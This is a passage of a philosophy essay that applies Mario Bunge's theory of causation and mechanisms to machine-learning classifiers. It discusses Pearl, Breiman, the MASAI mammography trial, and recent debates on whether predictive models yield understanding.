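In *The Threefold Meaning of the Word "Causality"*, which opens the book, Bunge distinguishes three meanings of the word. Causation is the connection between a cause and its effect, such as a flame and the burn it produces. The causal principle states the general form of this connection, for example "The same cause always produces the same effect". Causal determinism is the doctrine that everything happens according to the causal principle. Bunge thought that causation is real and that the principle holds approximately in certain fields, but he rejected the doctrine.

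He also wanted a more careful wording of the principle. The simplest version is a conditional, "if C happens, E happens." Adding that E always happens makes this a law rather than a report of one occasion. Adding that E happens only if C does ties E to C in particular, so that causes and effects correspond one to one. These conditions could all hold between two events neither of which causes the other, such as a sharp fall in the barometer and a storm, if on some coast one never came without the other. Bunge therefore added a "genetic" connection (in the sense of genesis), meaning that the cause brings the effect into being. The full principle is that whenever C happens, and only then, it produces E.

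The one-to-one condition is strict. Bacteria, viruses and fungi can all produce pneumonia, so pneumonia in general has no single cause. The principle fits only narrower kinds, such as the pneumonia that one species of bacterium produces.

Hume objected that nobody can observe a cause producing its effect. We observe only that events of one kind regularly follow events of another. Bunge replied that this objection assumes we may talk only about what people can experience. He pointed out that John Locke, himself an empiricist, had called heat the cause of fluidity in wax because heat constantly produces it. Locke's followers kept the idea of a constant connection but dropped the idea that causes produce their effects. Bunge's reply is fair, since physicists also accept atoms and fields on the evidence of their effects. But it doesn't tell us how to recognise production in a particular case,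 so we need his account of mechanisms for that.

### Caused, determined and predictable

Corazzon, in *Selected bibliography on the Scientific Philosophy of Mario Bunge*, reprints part of the preface to *Causality*, where Bunge calls the causal principle "neither a panacea nor a superstition". He treats causation there as one kind of determination, his wider term for the lawful ways in which things come about. Other kinds include statistical determination, in which, roughly, many irregular events add up to a regular result; structural determination, in which a whole affects how its parts behave; and what he called dialectical determination, in which change comes from opposed tendencies. Bunge later said he had enlarged determinism to include noncausal categories instead of becoming an indeterminist.

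On this view, an outside influence distinguishes causal change from other kinds of change. Ingthorsson (2019), in *Mario Bunge and the Current Revival of Causal Realism*, gives inertial motion and spontaneous decay as examples of noncausal change. A body coasting through empty space keeps its speed and direction without anything pushing it, and an unstable atomic nucleus decays without anything setting it off.

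Yet both are highly predictable. Half of any large sample of iodine-131 decays in about eight days, so an eighth of it is left after 24 days, although no outside event makes a given nucleus decay when it does. Conversely, the fall of a die has causes, but the players cannot predict it, because prediction depends on what people know and can measure. Bunge criticised philosophers who treated determination and predictability as the same thing. Defining causation by predictability would turn a question about the world into one about the forecaster. For the same reason, he could not accept Hempel and Oppenheim's claim that explanation and prediction differ only in their timing.

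### Why a pixel value cannot be a cause

In Bunge's metaphysics, the world consists of things. A thing's state is the values of all its properties at one time. An event is a change in a thing from a state s to a different state s′, and a process is a succession of such changes. A cause is an event in one thing that produces a change of state in another.

It follows that neither things nor properties can cause anything. Orensanz (2022), in *La causalité selon Mario Bunge et Graham Harman*, quotes a passage from Bunge's *Chasing Reality* (2006) that applies this to biology. According to the passage, scientists should say that a gene's activation leads it to take part in biochemical reactions that eventually give rise to a trait, rather than that the gene causes the trait. Orensanz admits having missed this point and thinks other readers often do.

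The same passage mentions Hooke's law, which makes the stretch of an elastic body proportional to the load on it. Written for changes, the law is

Δx = ΔF / k

where ΔF is the added load, Δx the added stretch and k the stiffness of the spring. If k is 200 newtons per metre, hanging a weight of 10 newtons on the spring lengthens it by 5 centimetres. The hanging is the cause and the lengthening is the effect. The load and the length are only properties.

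A pixel value is a number that records how much radiation reached one spot on a detector. It too is a property, so on Bunge's account it cannot cause a classifier's label, let alone a disease. This is an inference, since he was not writing about classifiers in these passages. A causal explanation would have to say that X-rays changed the charge on the detector, that reading out the charge changed a computer's memory, and that this set off changes in the processor that ended with a word on a screen. Likewise, "asthma lowered the risk of death" would become a statement about doctors who moved patients to intensive care and what happened to the patients there.

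This is useful in practice because it makes people say what changed. A doctor can read "asthma lowers the risk" off the pneumonia records without noticing anything wrong. A doctor who asks which event in the patient's treatment lowered the risk will find that it was intensive care, or at least that the records don't mention intensive care. Pearl's do(X = x) partly does the same, because someone or something has to set the value of X.

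### Black-box theories

In the 1960s Bunge compared scientific theories to boxes with dials on the outside. The dials stand for external variables, which describe a thing as a whole and which people can observe or measure, such as its shape, colour, temperature or voltage. The parts inside the box stand for internal variables, such as atomic weight, which describe hypothetical features that nobody sees directly. A black-box theory contains only external variables. His examples were thermodynamics and stimulus–response psychology, which relates what an animal meets with to what it does and leaves out what happens in between. The summary equation for photosynthesis is of the same kind:

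6H₂O + 6CO₂ → C₆H₁₂O₆ + 6O₂

The chemical equation for photosynthesis lists the materials that go in and come out, and their proportions, but it doesn't show how a leaf turns water and carbon dioxide into sugar.

People praise such theories for their generality, and sometimes for avoiding entities whose existence is in doubt. Thermodynamics applies to both steam engines and refrigerators, and a physicist who doubted that atoms exist could still use it. Bunge took these theories seriously enough to write *A General Black Box Theory*, which Corazzon lists under 1963.

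A gas is a good illustration of what they leave out. At a fixed temperature, the pressure p and volume V of a thin gas obey the rule that pV is constant. Anyone who knows the rule can predict that halving the volume will double the pressure, but the rule contains no reason why it should. Now suppose that the gas consists of N molecules, each of mass m, in a cube with sides of length L. A molecule that approaches one wall at speed v bounces back and gives the wall a push of 2mv. It returns after a time 2L/v, so its average force on the wall is mv²/L. Adding up the forces of all the molecules and dividing by the area of the wall, L², gives

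p = Nm⟨v²⟩ / V

where ⟨v²⟩ is the average of v² over the molecules and V is L³. The temperature fixes ⟨v²⟩, so pV stays constant. Squeezing the gas into half the space doubles the pressure because each patch of wall now takes twice as many blows.

The molecular account also indicates where the rule will fail. Its derivation ignores the space the molecules take up and the attraction between them, and both matter in a very dense gas. Someone with only the rule would have to discover its limits when its predictions failed, much as a hospital might discover a classifier's limits after a distribution shift.

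In Bunge's sense, a black-box theory relates inputs to outputs without describing the mechanism that connects them. Engineers use the term differently, calling a neural network a black box because nobody can follow how it reaches its output. The logistic regression model that the pneumonia researchers chose has weights that anyone can read, but it would still be a black-box theory of pneumonia in Bunge's sense, because it relates facts such as age and medical history to death without describing anything that happens inside the lung. Opening up a neural network would reveal processes in the network, but not those in the lung, unless some internal feature turned out to represent them.

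### From subsumption to mechanism

Bunge (1997), in *Mechanism and Explanation*, defines a mechanism as what makes a concrete system work, and holds that a proper explanation shows a lawful mechanism. He used the word "mechanismic" because "mechanistic" suggests levers and gears, whereas a mechanism may be chemical, biological or social. For Bunge, a mechanism is also always a process. He would call the movement of a watch's wheels its mechanism, and thought it a mistake to use the word for their arrangement, as many philosophers would.

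Bunge thought Hempel and Oppenheim's covering-law model captures only the logical side of explanation. From the law that copper expands when heated, we can deduce that a heated copper rod will expand, but we learn only that the rod behaved as copper does. A mechanismic explanation can also be a deduction from laws, as in the gas example, so Bunge considered the two models consistent. But its laws describe the internal process that produces the effect. When copper is heated, its atoms vibrate more widely, and because they resist being pushed together more strongly than being pulled apart, the average distance between them grows.

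Bunge counts functional relations and rate equations as purely descriptive, however exact they are. This includes the rule for the decay of iodine-131 and, presumably, any formula that turns input features into a probability. In *Chasing Reality*, Bunge holds that genuine explanations throughout science appeal to causal laws and to mechanisms that people cannot directly observe, not just to empirical generalisations.

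Much of the 1997 article concerns social science, where the mechanism often lies at a different level from the facts it explains. For example, birth rates may fall when incomes in a country rise. Income levels and birth rates are both properties of a whole society, and saying that one change follows the other is a black-box statement. Bunge's procedure is to trace how the first change affects individuals, and then how their actions together produce the second. Higher incomes change the circumstances of families, who might no longer count on children to support them in old age. Couples then choose to have fewer children, and together their choices lower the birth rate.

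Bunge held that a proposed mechanism should be taken seriously only if it is concrete, lawful and scrutable. A concrete mechanism is a process in material things, which for Bunge include anything that has energy and can change, such as light. Lawfulness rules out miracles, and scrutability rules out hidden powers that nobody could investigate.

According to Bunge, the first two conditions rule out algorithms, because algorithms are formal devices. He regarded mathematical objects as fictions that exist only in the brains of those who think of them. On this view, an algorithm has no energy, undergoes no changes and cannot push anything, so a classifier's formula does not describe a mechanism, even if it includes all the weights. But a computer that runs an algorithm is a concrete thing, so this does not settle whether a running network counts as a mechanism.

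### From the infection to the film

Take a classifier that labels chest films as showing pneumonia or not. This application of Bunge's ideas is again an inference from his texts. The classifier computes

p = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

where the x's are pixel values and p is the probability of pneumonia. Suppose it has learned that a light patch low in the lung raises p. That is a functional relation between properties of an image and a label.

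The process that makes the patch begins when bacteria reach the air sacs of the lung and multiply. Cells in the sacs detect them and release chemical signals, which make the walls of nearby blood vessels leak. Fluid and white blood cells pass into the sacs and displace the air. An X-ray beam now has more matter to cross. If a beam of intensity I₀ enters material of thickness d, the intensity that comes out is

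I = I₀e^(−μd)

where μ is larger for denser material. With rounded, illustrative values of 0.2 per centimetre for lung full of fluid and 0.05 for lung full of air, a region 4 centimetres thick lets through 45% of the beam in the first case and 82% in the second. Radiation darkens film, so the part of the film behind the fluid comes out lighter.

At each step here, one thing changes another. Whether a particular X-ray photon gets through is a matter of chance, so the process includes statistical determination as well as causation, which Bunge's view allows. He also considered isolated causal chains fictions, and this one is simplified, since blood flow, fever and treatment all affect it along the way.

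Someone who knows the process can work out things that the classifier's rule does not contain. A failing heart raises the pressure in the blood vessels, which also fills the air sacs with fluid and lightens the film in the same way. That person can therefore expect a classifier that relies on light patches to mistake some heart failure for pneumonia, and can expect antibiotics not to help those patients. Testing the classifier on people with heart failure would reveal the same error, but only if somebody thought to run that test.

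The classifier also works from effect to cause, since it predicts "pneumonia" from a patch that the infection produced. This would be true even if its labels were always right, just as someone who correctly infers the height of a flagpole from its shadow is still working from effect to cause.

However, a shortcut can also have a mechanism, so having one is not enough to make a feature good evidence. The printed mark appears on films from hospital A because a doctor refers the patient there and a machine stamps the film, and anyone can investigate these processes. Asking for a mechanism helps here mainly by showing what would have to stay the same for each feature to remain reliable.

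### How deep a mechanism has to go

In *Explanations by mechanisms in the social sciences*, Opp (2005) raises a problem for anyone who accepts only explanations by mechanisms. His main opponents are the sociologists Peter Hedström and Richard Swedberg, but the argument also applies to Bunge's idea of a proper explanation.

Opp's example is the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig in October 1989, which the liberalisation of other Eastern European countries helped to start. In Opp's account, liberalisation increased people's discontent and their belief that they could achieve something. They talked, encouraged each other to act, and gathered on the Karl Marx Square, near a church where people already met for Monday prayers. This is a mechanism, but it does not explain why discontent leads people to encourage each other. Perhaps discontent activates a norm that one ought to be politically active.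 Then one has to explain how discontent activates the norm and how the norm leads to encouragement.

A chain with n intermediate steps has n + 1 links, and each link is a black box until someone finds a mechanism for it. Each discovery therefore adds black boxes, which leads to the absurd conclusion that anyone who objects to them should prefer not to look for mechanisms at all. There is also no obvious place to stop looking. In the pneumonia chain, for example, the exponential law for X-rays is itself only a functional relation. It results from photons scattering off electrons or knocking them out of atoms, and those processes have further physics beneath them.

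Opp proposes a more liberal view, on which finding a correlation is already progress and finding a mechanism for it is further progress. Bunge could accept most of this, since he thought theories vary in depth, with black-box theories the shallowest. He could add that the number of boxes is a poor measure of progress. After the gas derivation, we still don't know why molecules bounce off walls, but we do know why halving the volume doubles the pressure, and the remaining question is about matter in general, not only gases. But he can't easily keep a sharp boundary between description and proper explanation, because the law for X-rays is part of the mechanism when we are explaining the light patch and mere description when we are explaining how matter absorbs radiation.

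Opp and Bunge also disagree about what a mechanism is. For Opp, a variable inserted between two others need only correlate with them to count as one. For example, the middle and upper classes protest more often than the lower class, and their members tend to be more dissatisfied and more confident of their influence. Opp would count these attitudes as a mechanism even if class does not cause them. Bunge would presumably see this as one more functional relation. His stricter requirement seems justified for medical classifiers. Without it, a researcher who found that a variable called "opacity" statistically links the pixels to the diagnosis would have a mechanism for pneumonia without knowing anything about lungs.

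### Action and reaction

Bunge himself pointed out a difficulty in the idea of one thing acting on another. Physics knows of no one-way actions. By Newton's third law, if two bodies act on each other,

F₁₂ = −F₂₁

so the forces are equal, opposite and simultaneous. A ball that breaks a window pushes on the glass exactly as hard as the glass pushes on the ball, and we call the ball the cause because we care more about windows. Ingthorsson quotes Bunge's conclusion that it is "ontologically inadequate" to divide an interaction into cause and effect.

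Bunge nevertheless kept the division as a useful approximation, and Ingthorsson identifies four of his reasons. One is that the reaction is often too small to matter. The Earth accelerates a falling one-kilogram stone at 9.8 metres per second squared, while the stone accelerates the Earth at about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁴. Another is that the action usually comes first, as the ball is moving before it reaches the window. Bunge also noted that some processes, such as the decay of a particle called a pion, are not interactions. His most serious reason was that an action does not produce its reaction, so a theory that made one the cause of the other would lose the idea of production.

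Ingthorsson answers that the ball's earlier motion is not yet an action on the window, and that motion is relative, so the window is moving just as much as the ball. In production, the cause is the whole interaction and the effect is the resulting change in both bodies. Although the forces are symmetrical, production runs in only one direction, from the collision to the broken glass.

This is convincing, and Bunge could accept it with little change to his view. The point about pions is no obstacle, since he holds that not every change has a cause. The revised account also fits pneumonia better. Much of the fluid in the air sacs comes from the body's response to the bacteria, so the light patch results from an interaction between the infection and the patient. This is one reason doctors sometimes treat the inflammation as well as the bacteria.

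### Deaths from lack of treatment

Suppose a hospital follows the asthma rule and sends an asthmatic patient home, and the patient dies. Most people would say that lack of treatment caused the death. On Bunge's account it could not have, because only events can be causes and a lack of treatment is not an event. He also could not call "untreated" a property of the patient, since he held that real things have no negative properties.

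The difficulty depends on what kind of thing a cause is taken to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* contrasts events with facts. Brutus's stabbing of Caesar was an event that took place in the Senate on the Ides of March, whereas the fact that Brutus stabbed Caesar is abstract and has no location. A philosopher who lets facts be causes can count the fact that nobody treated the patient as a cause, but Bunge cannot.

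His best reply is to reword the claim, as he did with the gene. The infection killed the patient by filling the lungs and depriving the blood of oxygen, and treatment would have interrupted that process. The discharge from hospital was also an event, but it did harm only by preventing treatment. This is a complete account of what produced the death.

But suppose a hospital admits one of two asthmatic patients with the same infection and sends the other home. To explain why only the patient at home dies, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened under treatment. This is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, and his formalism handles it easily because "no treatment" is one value of a variable. Difference-making, the view that X causes Y if intervening on X would change Y, therefore deals more naturally with omissions. That is a serious advantage in medicine, and the asthma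 rule was dangerous because it would lead a hospital to leave patients untreated.

### Which processes count

Sadovnikov (2004), in *Systemism, Social Laws, and the Limits of Social Theory*, places mechanism and mechanismic explanation among the most problematic notions in Bunge's book *The Sociology-Philosophy Connection*. One worry is that the idea of mechanism is vague. "What makes a system tick" is a metaphor, and Opp complains that people often use "mechanism" vaguely and inconsistently. Bunge's conditions make the idea more definite because they exclude algorithms and occult powers, and his insistence on processes excludes static structures.

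The lawfulness condition is hard to apply outside natural science, though. Sadovnikov notes that Bunge says in one place that no known laws explain the collapse of the Soviet Union, and in another that there are plausible candidates for laws of social change. If we know so few social laws, it is hard to tell whether a proposed social mechanism is lawful. The pneumonia records are an example, because the asthmatic patients owed their better chances to a policy that a hospital could quickly change. Bunge might reply that every policy depends on lawful processes in people's brains and in organisations, whether or not anyone has formulated the laws. That may be true, but the condition then no longer helps us tell good proposals from bad ones.

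The laws are much better known in the lung, where the harder problem is deciding which processes belong to the mechanism that produces the light patch. While the air sacs fill with fluid, the patient's hair grows and the stomach digests lunch. All of these processes are concrete, lawful and open to investigation, so to find the ones that produce the patch we have to ask what would happen if someone interfered with them. Cutting the patient's hair would not change the patch, but stopping the leak from the blood vessels early enough would prevent much of it.

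## The view that accurate prediction is enough, or can itself yield understanding

Pearl and Bunge both ask for more than an ordinary classifier supplies. Pearl wants to know what would happen under an intervention, and Bunge wants to know what process produces the phenomenon. There are two independent objections to their demands. The first is that accurate prediction could be a sufficient aim even if it explains nothing. For example, a hospital that only needs to know which films show disease may not need to know about interventions or underlying processes. The second is that an accurate model might help people understand the phenomenon even if nobody can follow how the model works.

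### Breiman's two cultures

The statistician Leo Breiman, who spent thirteen years as a consultant between academic posts, described nature in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) as a box that turns inputs x into responses y. Statisticians may want to predict the responses to future inputs, or to learn how nature connects the two. By his estimate, 98% of statisticians assumed a formula for the inside of the box, such as a linear equation with random noise, and used the data to estimate its parameters. The other 2% treated the inside as unknown and looked for any function that predicted y well, such as a decision tree or a neural network.

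Breiman traced his preference for the second culture to his consulting work. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know which of thousands of compounds might be toxic, and many toxic compounds contain chlorine or related elements. A mass spectrum, which records the weights of the fragments a molecule breaks into, was quick and cheap to measure, but only a trained chemist could work out a compound's structure from it. Breiman had the spectra of 30,000 compounds of known structure, and he built a decision tree from 25,000 of them and tested it on the rest. It was 95% accurate both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. The agency did not need to know why a compound contained chlorine, but building the tree did require chemistry. Breiman's team researched the traces that chlorine leaves in a spectrum and used them to design 1,500 yes-or-no questions that could be used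 in the tree. An earlier project to forecast ozone in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables failed because it gave too many false alarms.

Breiman objects to the first culture because conclusions drawn from a fitted formula describe the formula, and may be wrong about nature if the formula is a poor model of it. One well-known statistician looked for sex discrimination in a university's salaries by fitting a linear equation with gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The gender coefficient was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination without asking whether a linear equation suited the data. Tests of fit offer little protection against this mistake. When Breiman simulated data with seven input variables and a controlled amount of curvature, the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. Different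 models of the same data can therefore pass all the tests and still lead to different conclusions about nature. Breiman preferred to test a model by comparing its predictions for new cases with the actual outcomes.

This is a good reason to distrust explanations read off a regression table. But predictive accuracy cannot show which of several rival causal explanations is right either. In the hospital example, the same classifier is right for 90% of patients whether hospital A infects people or merely admits people who are already sick. Breiman also claimed that algorithmic models can give more reliable information than data models about how inputs and outputs are related. That may be true, but for Pearl this relation is still only an association.

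In their comments on Breiman's paper, the statisticians David Cox and Bradley Efron objected that prediction is seldom the final aim. Efron wrote that most statistical surveys ultimately try to identify causes. Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, quotes both with approval. Pearl had once thought Breiman was contrasting descriptive models with causal ones, but on rereading the paper he decided that both cultures were descriptive and that only one produced interpretable models. He still concedes much to Breiman, since his own hybrid of causal models and data fitting leaves estimation to opaque algorithms.

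Pearl's post includes an exchange with his colleague Ying Nian Wu, who argued that all models, including causal ones, are for prediction. On Wu's view, a causal model predicts P(y | do(x)), and the only difference is that the new cases come from a changed distribution. Pearl replied that putting all models in one category hides what information each needs. Wu is right that one can predict the result of an action, and "prediction is enough" is much easier to defend if it covers such predictions. But accuracy on held-out records does not show whether those predictions are right.

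Domenico Napoletani, Marco Panza and Daniele Struppa call research done without a theory of its subject "agnostic science". Researchers collect large and varied data about a phenomenon and apply general mathematical techniques, expecting these to answer most of the relevant questions even though the mathematics does not reflect the phenomenon's structure. Some philosophers expect machine learning to divide science between purely predictive work of this kind and a search for explanations, which will continue because people value explanations for more than the predictions they provide.

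Such a division would work badly wherever people act on the forecasts. The asthma rule predicted deaths correctly, but the researchers needed an explanation to see that hospitals should not use it to decide whom to admit. A defender of prediction can answer that an experiment would also have shown this, without any explanation.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best example of such an experiment is MASAI, a breast cancer screening trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to have their mammograms read with or without AI support, and later excluded 19. This left 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the other, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate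 With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to look at. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* identifies it as a convolutional neural network, a type of model often used for images.

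Some cancers come to light only after a normal screening result and before the next screening. These are called interval cancers, and the trial counts them as cancers that screening missed:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

For every 1,000 women, screening found 6.4 cancers in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, with 1.55 and 1.76 interval cancers respectively. This gives a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and about 74% without it (the published figure is 73.8%), a statistically significant difference. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer got a correct negative result. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

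Some news reports make the result for interval cancers sound stronger than it is. The AI group had 82 and the other group had 93, a ratio of 0.88 after adjusting for group size, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand that an increase of up to 20% would count as no worse, and 1.18 is just inside that limit. So the trial gives good evidence that AI support does not make interval cancers much more common, but the 12% reduction could easily be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), though the paper reports these differences only descriptively.

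Another weakness of the formula is that finding more harmless cancers also raises sensitivity. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have appeared after the two years of follow-up, and others might never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis, the detection of harmless cancers.

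Even so, the trial strongly supports the view that prediction can be a sufficient aim. The radiologists found more cancers with less work, and nobody had to know how the network reached its scores. Because the researchers assigned the reading method at random, the trial also justifies the causal claim that using the software this way raised the number of cancers found.

That claim is about screening. The trial shows nothing about what causes breast cancer, because the choice of reading method could not affect whether a woman already had a tumour when she was screened. To learn what causes tumours, researchers would have to vary something that might produce or prevent them, such as a hormone treatment.

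This success does not undermine Pearl's argument, since he accepts that recognition needs little causal knowledge. The researchers also intervened and measured the result, as Pearl says one must without causal assumptions, instead of relying on accuracy alone. A trial of diagnostic reasoning described in Sánchez's review shows why this matters. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the cases, but physicians who could consult it scored 76%, against 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the trial still shows that a model can be far more accurate than the people using it without helping them much. A clinic that wanted to let the mammography software work without a radiologist would likewise need a new trial.

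### Sullivan and link uncertainty

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that a model does not have to be simple or transparent to help us understand a phenomenon. Many philosophers assume instead that scientists who choose an opaque model trade understanding for accuracy. According to Sullivan, whose argument Beisbart (2025) discusses in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, the obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific and empirical evidence for the connection between the model and the phenomenon. If there is plenty of such evidence, we can learn about the phenomenon from the model even though most of its calculations remain obscure.

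One of her examples is Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from patients' health records. Its success is evidence that the records contain causes of those diseases, or at least signs of them. Researchers could use this evidence to decide where to look, without first tracing the network's calculations.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart objected that Sullivan does not consider how-actually explanations. A how-possibly explanation gives a way something could have come about, and a how-actually explanation gives the way it did. Beisbart accepts that Deep Patient may show researchers new connections, but someone who has only its prediction still does not understand why a particular patient is ill. He adds that link uncertainty can be low because strong evidence shows that a model tracks correlations accurately, but that this does not help explain the correlations.

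The hospital example supports this objection. Thousands more films could make it practically certain that the mark goes with the disease in these hospitals without showing whether hospital A infects its patients. Sullivan could reply that evidence for the link need not be correlational and could include, for instance, tests of the hospital's water. But then the tests would provide the explanation, and the classifier would at most have given someone a reason to run them. Sullivan is right that opacity is not the only obstacle to understanding, and a perfectly transparent classifier would face the same problem.

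### Beisbart's attempt to reconcile the two sides

Beisbart thinks the two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by "provide understanding". He starts with what he calls the simple setting, in which a scientist has trained a network, uses it to predict an event p, such as a thunderstorm, and knows little else about it. To understand why p happens, the scientist needs an explanation, which Beisbart treats as an argument for p that includes something like a law, a cause or a mechanism. The explanation must be at least roughly correct. The scientist must also accept it for good reasons and be able to reason with it, for example to work out what would have happened under slightly different conditions.

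The network's prediction can be written as an argument:

(i) At time t₀, the weather variables had the values x.

(d) Their values at a later time t depend on x as the network's function f specifies.

(r) So at time t they have the values f(x).

Any explanation must come from (d), which is explanatory only if someone can break it down into laws, causes or mechanisms. A conventional weather simulation relies on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, which its programmers built into it. A network trained on past weather may contain something equivalent, but the scientist in the simple setting cannot tell. Beisbart compares this to trusting, perhaps correctly, that a friend knows where a party is, without knowing where to go yourself.

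In an apparent counterexample, Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of bodies in the solar system and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from its internal calculations. However, Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because the researchers had built the network so that certain parts represented forces between pairs of bodies, and had assumed Newton's second and third laws.

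Beisbart is more optimistic about what scientists can do by running a model many times. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger studied a model that predicts global temperature from influences on the Earth's energy balance. The model reproduced the observed warming only when they included human influences. Beisbart accepts that such a comparison can identify a partial cause, if changing the input would not also change other causes that the model omits. The pneumonia model fails this condition because asthma also led to patients receiving intensive care. Climate scientists can rule out many such problems because they already know a lot of the physics.

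This reconciliation is convincing. Networks can help people find explanations, but an accurate prediction does not by itself provide one. The reconciliation is also consistent with Pearl's argument, because the scientist's background knowledge supplies the causal assumptions. Beisbart allows that if a network succeeded over an extremely broad range of cases, it might be reasonable to infer that it tracks laws or causes. He thought the networks of 2025 were too narrow for this and left the question open. Breadth would be most useful if the cases included interventions, since many kinds of passive observation can still be consistent with several causal explanations.

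### Buijsman and models built for causal inference

Another way to get explanations from machine learning is to build the model for that purpose. Buijsman (2023), in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, assumes that explaining a phenomenon means giving its causes and saying what would have happened had they been different. To find these causes, researchers first need a causal diagram and then estimate how strongly each cause acts. Buijsman argues that machine learning can help with both steps.

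For the second step, he recommends a method called double machine learning. Suppose that a treatment T affects an outcome y, and that other recorded variables X affect both:

y = θT + g(X) + E₁

T = m(X) + E₂

Here θ is the effect of the treatment, g and m may be complicated functions, and E₁ and E₂ are random influences. In a common version of the method, one model predicts y from X alone and another predicts T from X alone. Subtracting the predictions leaves

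y − E[y | X] = θ(T − E[T | X]) + E₁

The function g no longer appears, so estimating θ only requires measuring how much the leftover part of the outcome changes with the leftover part of the treatment.

In an invented example, half the patients in a hospital are severely ill, and doctors give a drug to 90% of them and to 10% of the others, who are mildly ill. Without the drug, the risk of death is 60% for severely ill patients and 20% for mildly ill ones. The drug lowers the risk by 10 percentage points in both groups. But in the records, 46% of treated patients die and only 24% of untreated ones, so the drug looks harmful.

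From severity alone, one would predict that 51% of severely ill patients die and that they receive 0.9 doses on average. The treated patients had a death rate of 50%, one point below the prediction, and received 0.1 doses more than predicted. The untreated patients had a death rate of 60%, nine points above the prediction, and received 0.9 doses fewer. Both comparisons give the true effect, a reduction of 10 points per dose, and the result is the same for mildly ill patients. With only two levels of severity, the adjustment formula would be simpler, but neural networks can make such predictions with hundreds of variables and curved relationships.

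Buijsman's main example is a study of oil spills by Cao and colleagues. Starting from a causal diagram, they estimated that chemical dispersants increase the number and productivity of the cells that break down oil. They also estimated that dispersants increase the amount of oil degraded in very salty water but reduce it in less salty water. This looks like a real explanation, and it includes part of what Bunge would call the mechanism.

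The first step, finding the diagram, is less reliable. Buijsman describes a method in which neural networks generate data according to different candidate diagrams and another network identifies which data look most realistic. In a test where the true diagram was known, the method found one true arrow in 54 of 100 runs and reversed it in 35, and it added one false arrow in 95. If the diagram is wrong, double machine learning can give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

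Buijsman is much more cautious about models built only to predict. He discusses PkANN, a network cosmologists trained to imitate simulations of how matter is distributed in the universe. It matches the simulations to within 1% and runs far faster, so cosmologists can use it to find which values of the cosmological parameters would produce the distribution we observe. But the explanation comes from the physics in the simulations. Buijsman also hopes that researchers will be able to extract causal equations from ordinary networks and test them as candidate explanations, but he warns that the equations from a pneumonia model would include one in which asthma lowers the risk of death.

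He attributes that error to a confounder, the level of care. This is not quite right, because a confounder would have to influence both the asthma and the deaths, and here the asthma led to the extra care. The care was part of how asthma affected survival under the hospitals' policy. His practical point still holds, because equations that omit the care cannot show what would happen if the policy changed.

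Among those who argue that machine learning can yield understanding, Buijsman engages most directly with Pearl's argument, and he accepts it. He states that causal inference is impossible without a causal diagram, and he uses the networks for estimation. This is close to Pearl's own hybrid approach.

### Freeborn's criteria for understanding

Sullivan, Beisbart and Buijsman ask what people can understand with the help of a model. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, asks whether the system itself understands, in a deliberately thin sense that does not require consciousness or language. On this account, a system understands a property p of some target to the extent that it meets four criteria:

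- It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- The model tracks p systematically, without memorising cases.
- Stable "bridge principles" connect the model to the target, such as the steps that turn an X-ray into pixel values and an output score into a diagnosis.
- The system can use the model to derive p, at least approximately.

One test for memorising is to change things that should make no difference to p. If ω is a situation, π is such a change and p̂ is the system's prediction, then for a system S that has not merely memorised,

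p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω))

A chest X-ray classifier, for example, should give the same answer when the image is slightly brighter. Freeborn also expects that a system with understanding will have compressed its data, so that it does not need more storage for every new case.

One of Freeborn's examples is a small network trained on 262,144 points in space, each labelled with the value of a formula that equals zero on the surface of a doughnut shape. None of these points included the information that the shape has one hole, but the surface where the network's output is zero has one. Freeborn counts this as understanding and argues that networks often have this kind of understanding. But he thinks it is usually fractured, meaning that it consists of many locally reliable pieces instead of a few general principles.

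These criteria help separate systems that have learned a regularity from systems that have stored examples, but they do not require the system to represent causes. Freeborn says that a causal kind of understanding would have to track P(p | do(X = x)). He calls this a promising extension but does not develop it. He credits Kepler with understanding the planets' motions better than Tycho Brahe because Kepler could derive their positions from ellipses. Kepler's ellipses did not explain why the planets follow them, so Bunge would call his account only a good description.

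In the hospital example, a classifier that follows the printed mark fails Freeborn's test if stamping a film counts as a change that should not matter. A classifier that uses only the opacity could pass, and it would then understand something about the films, in Freeborn's sense, without containing any information about where the disease came from. Freeborn's account therefore does not conflict with Pearl's argument. It also leaves Beisbart's question open, since a system might meet all four criteria while its users understand nothing.

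### Vallverdú's reply to Pearl

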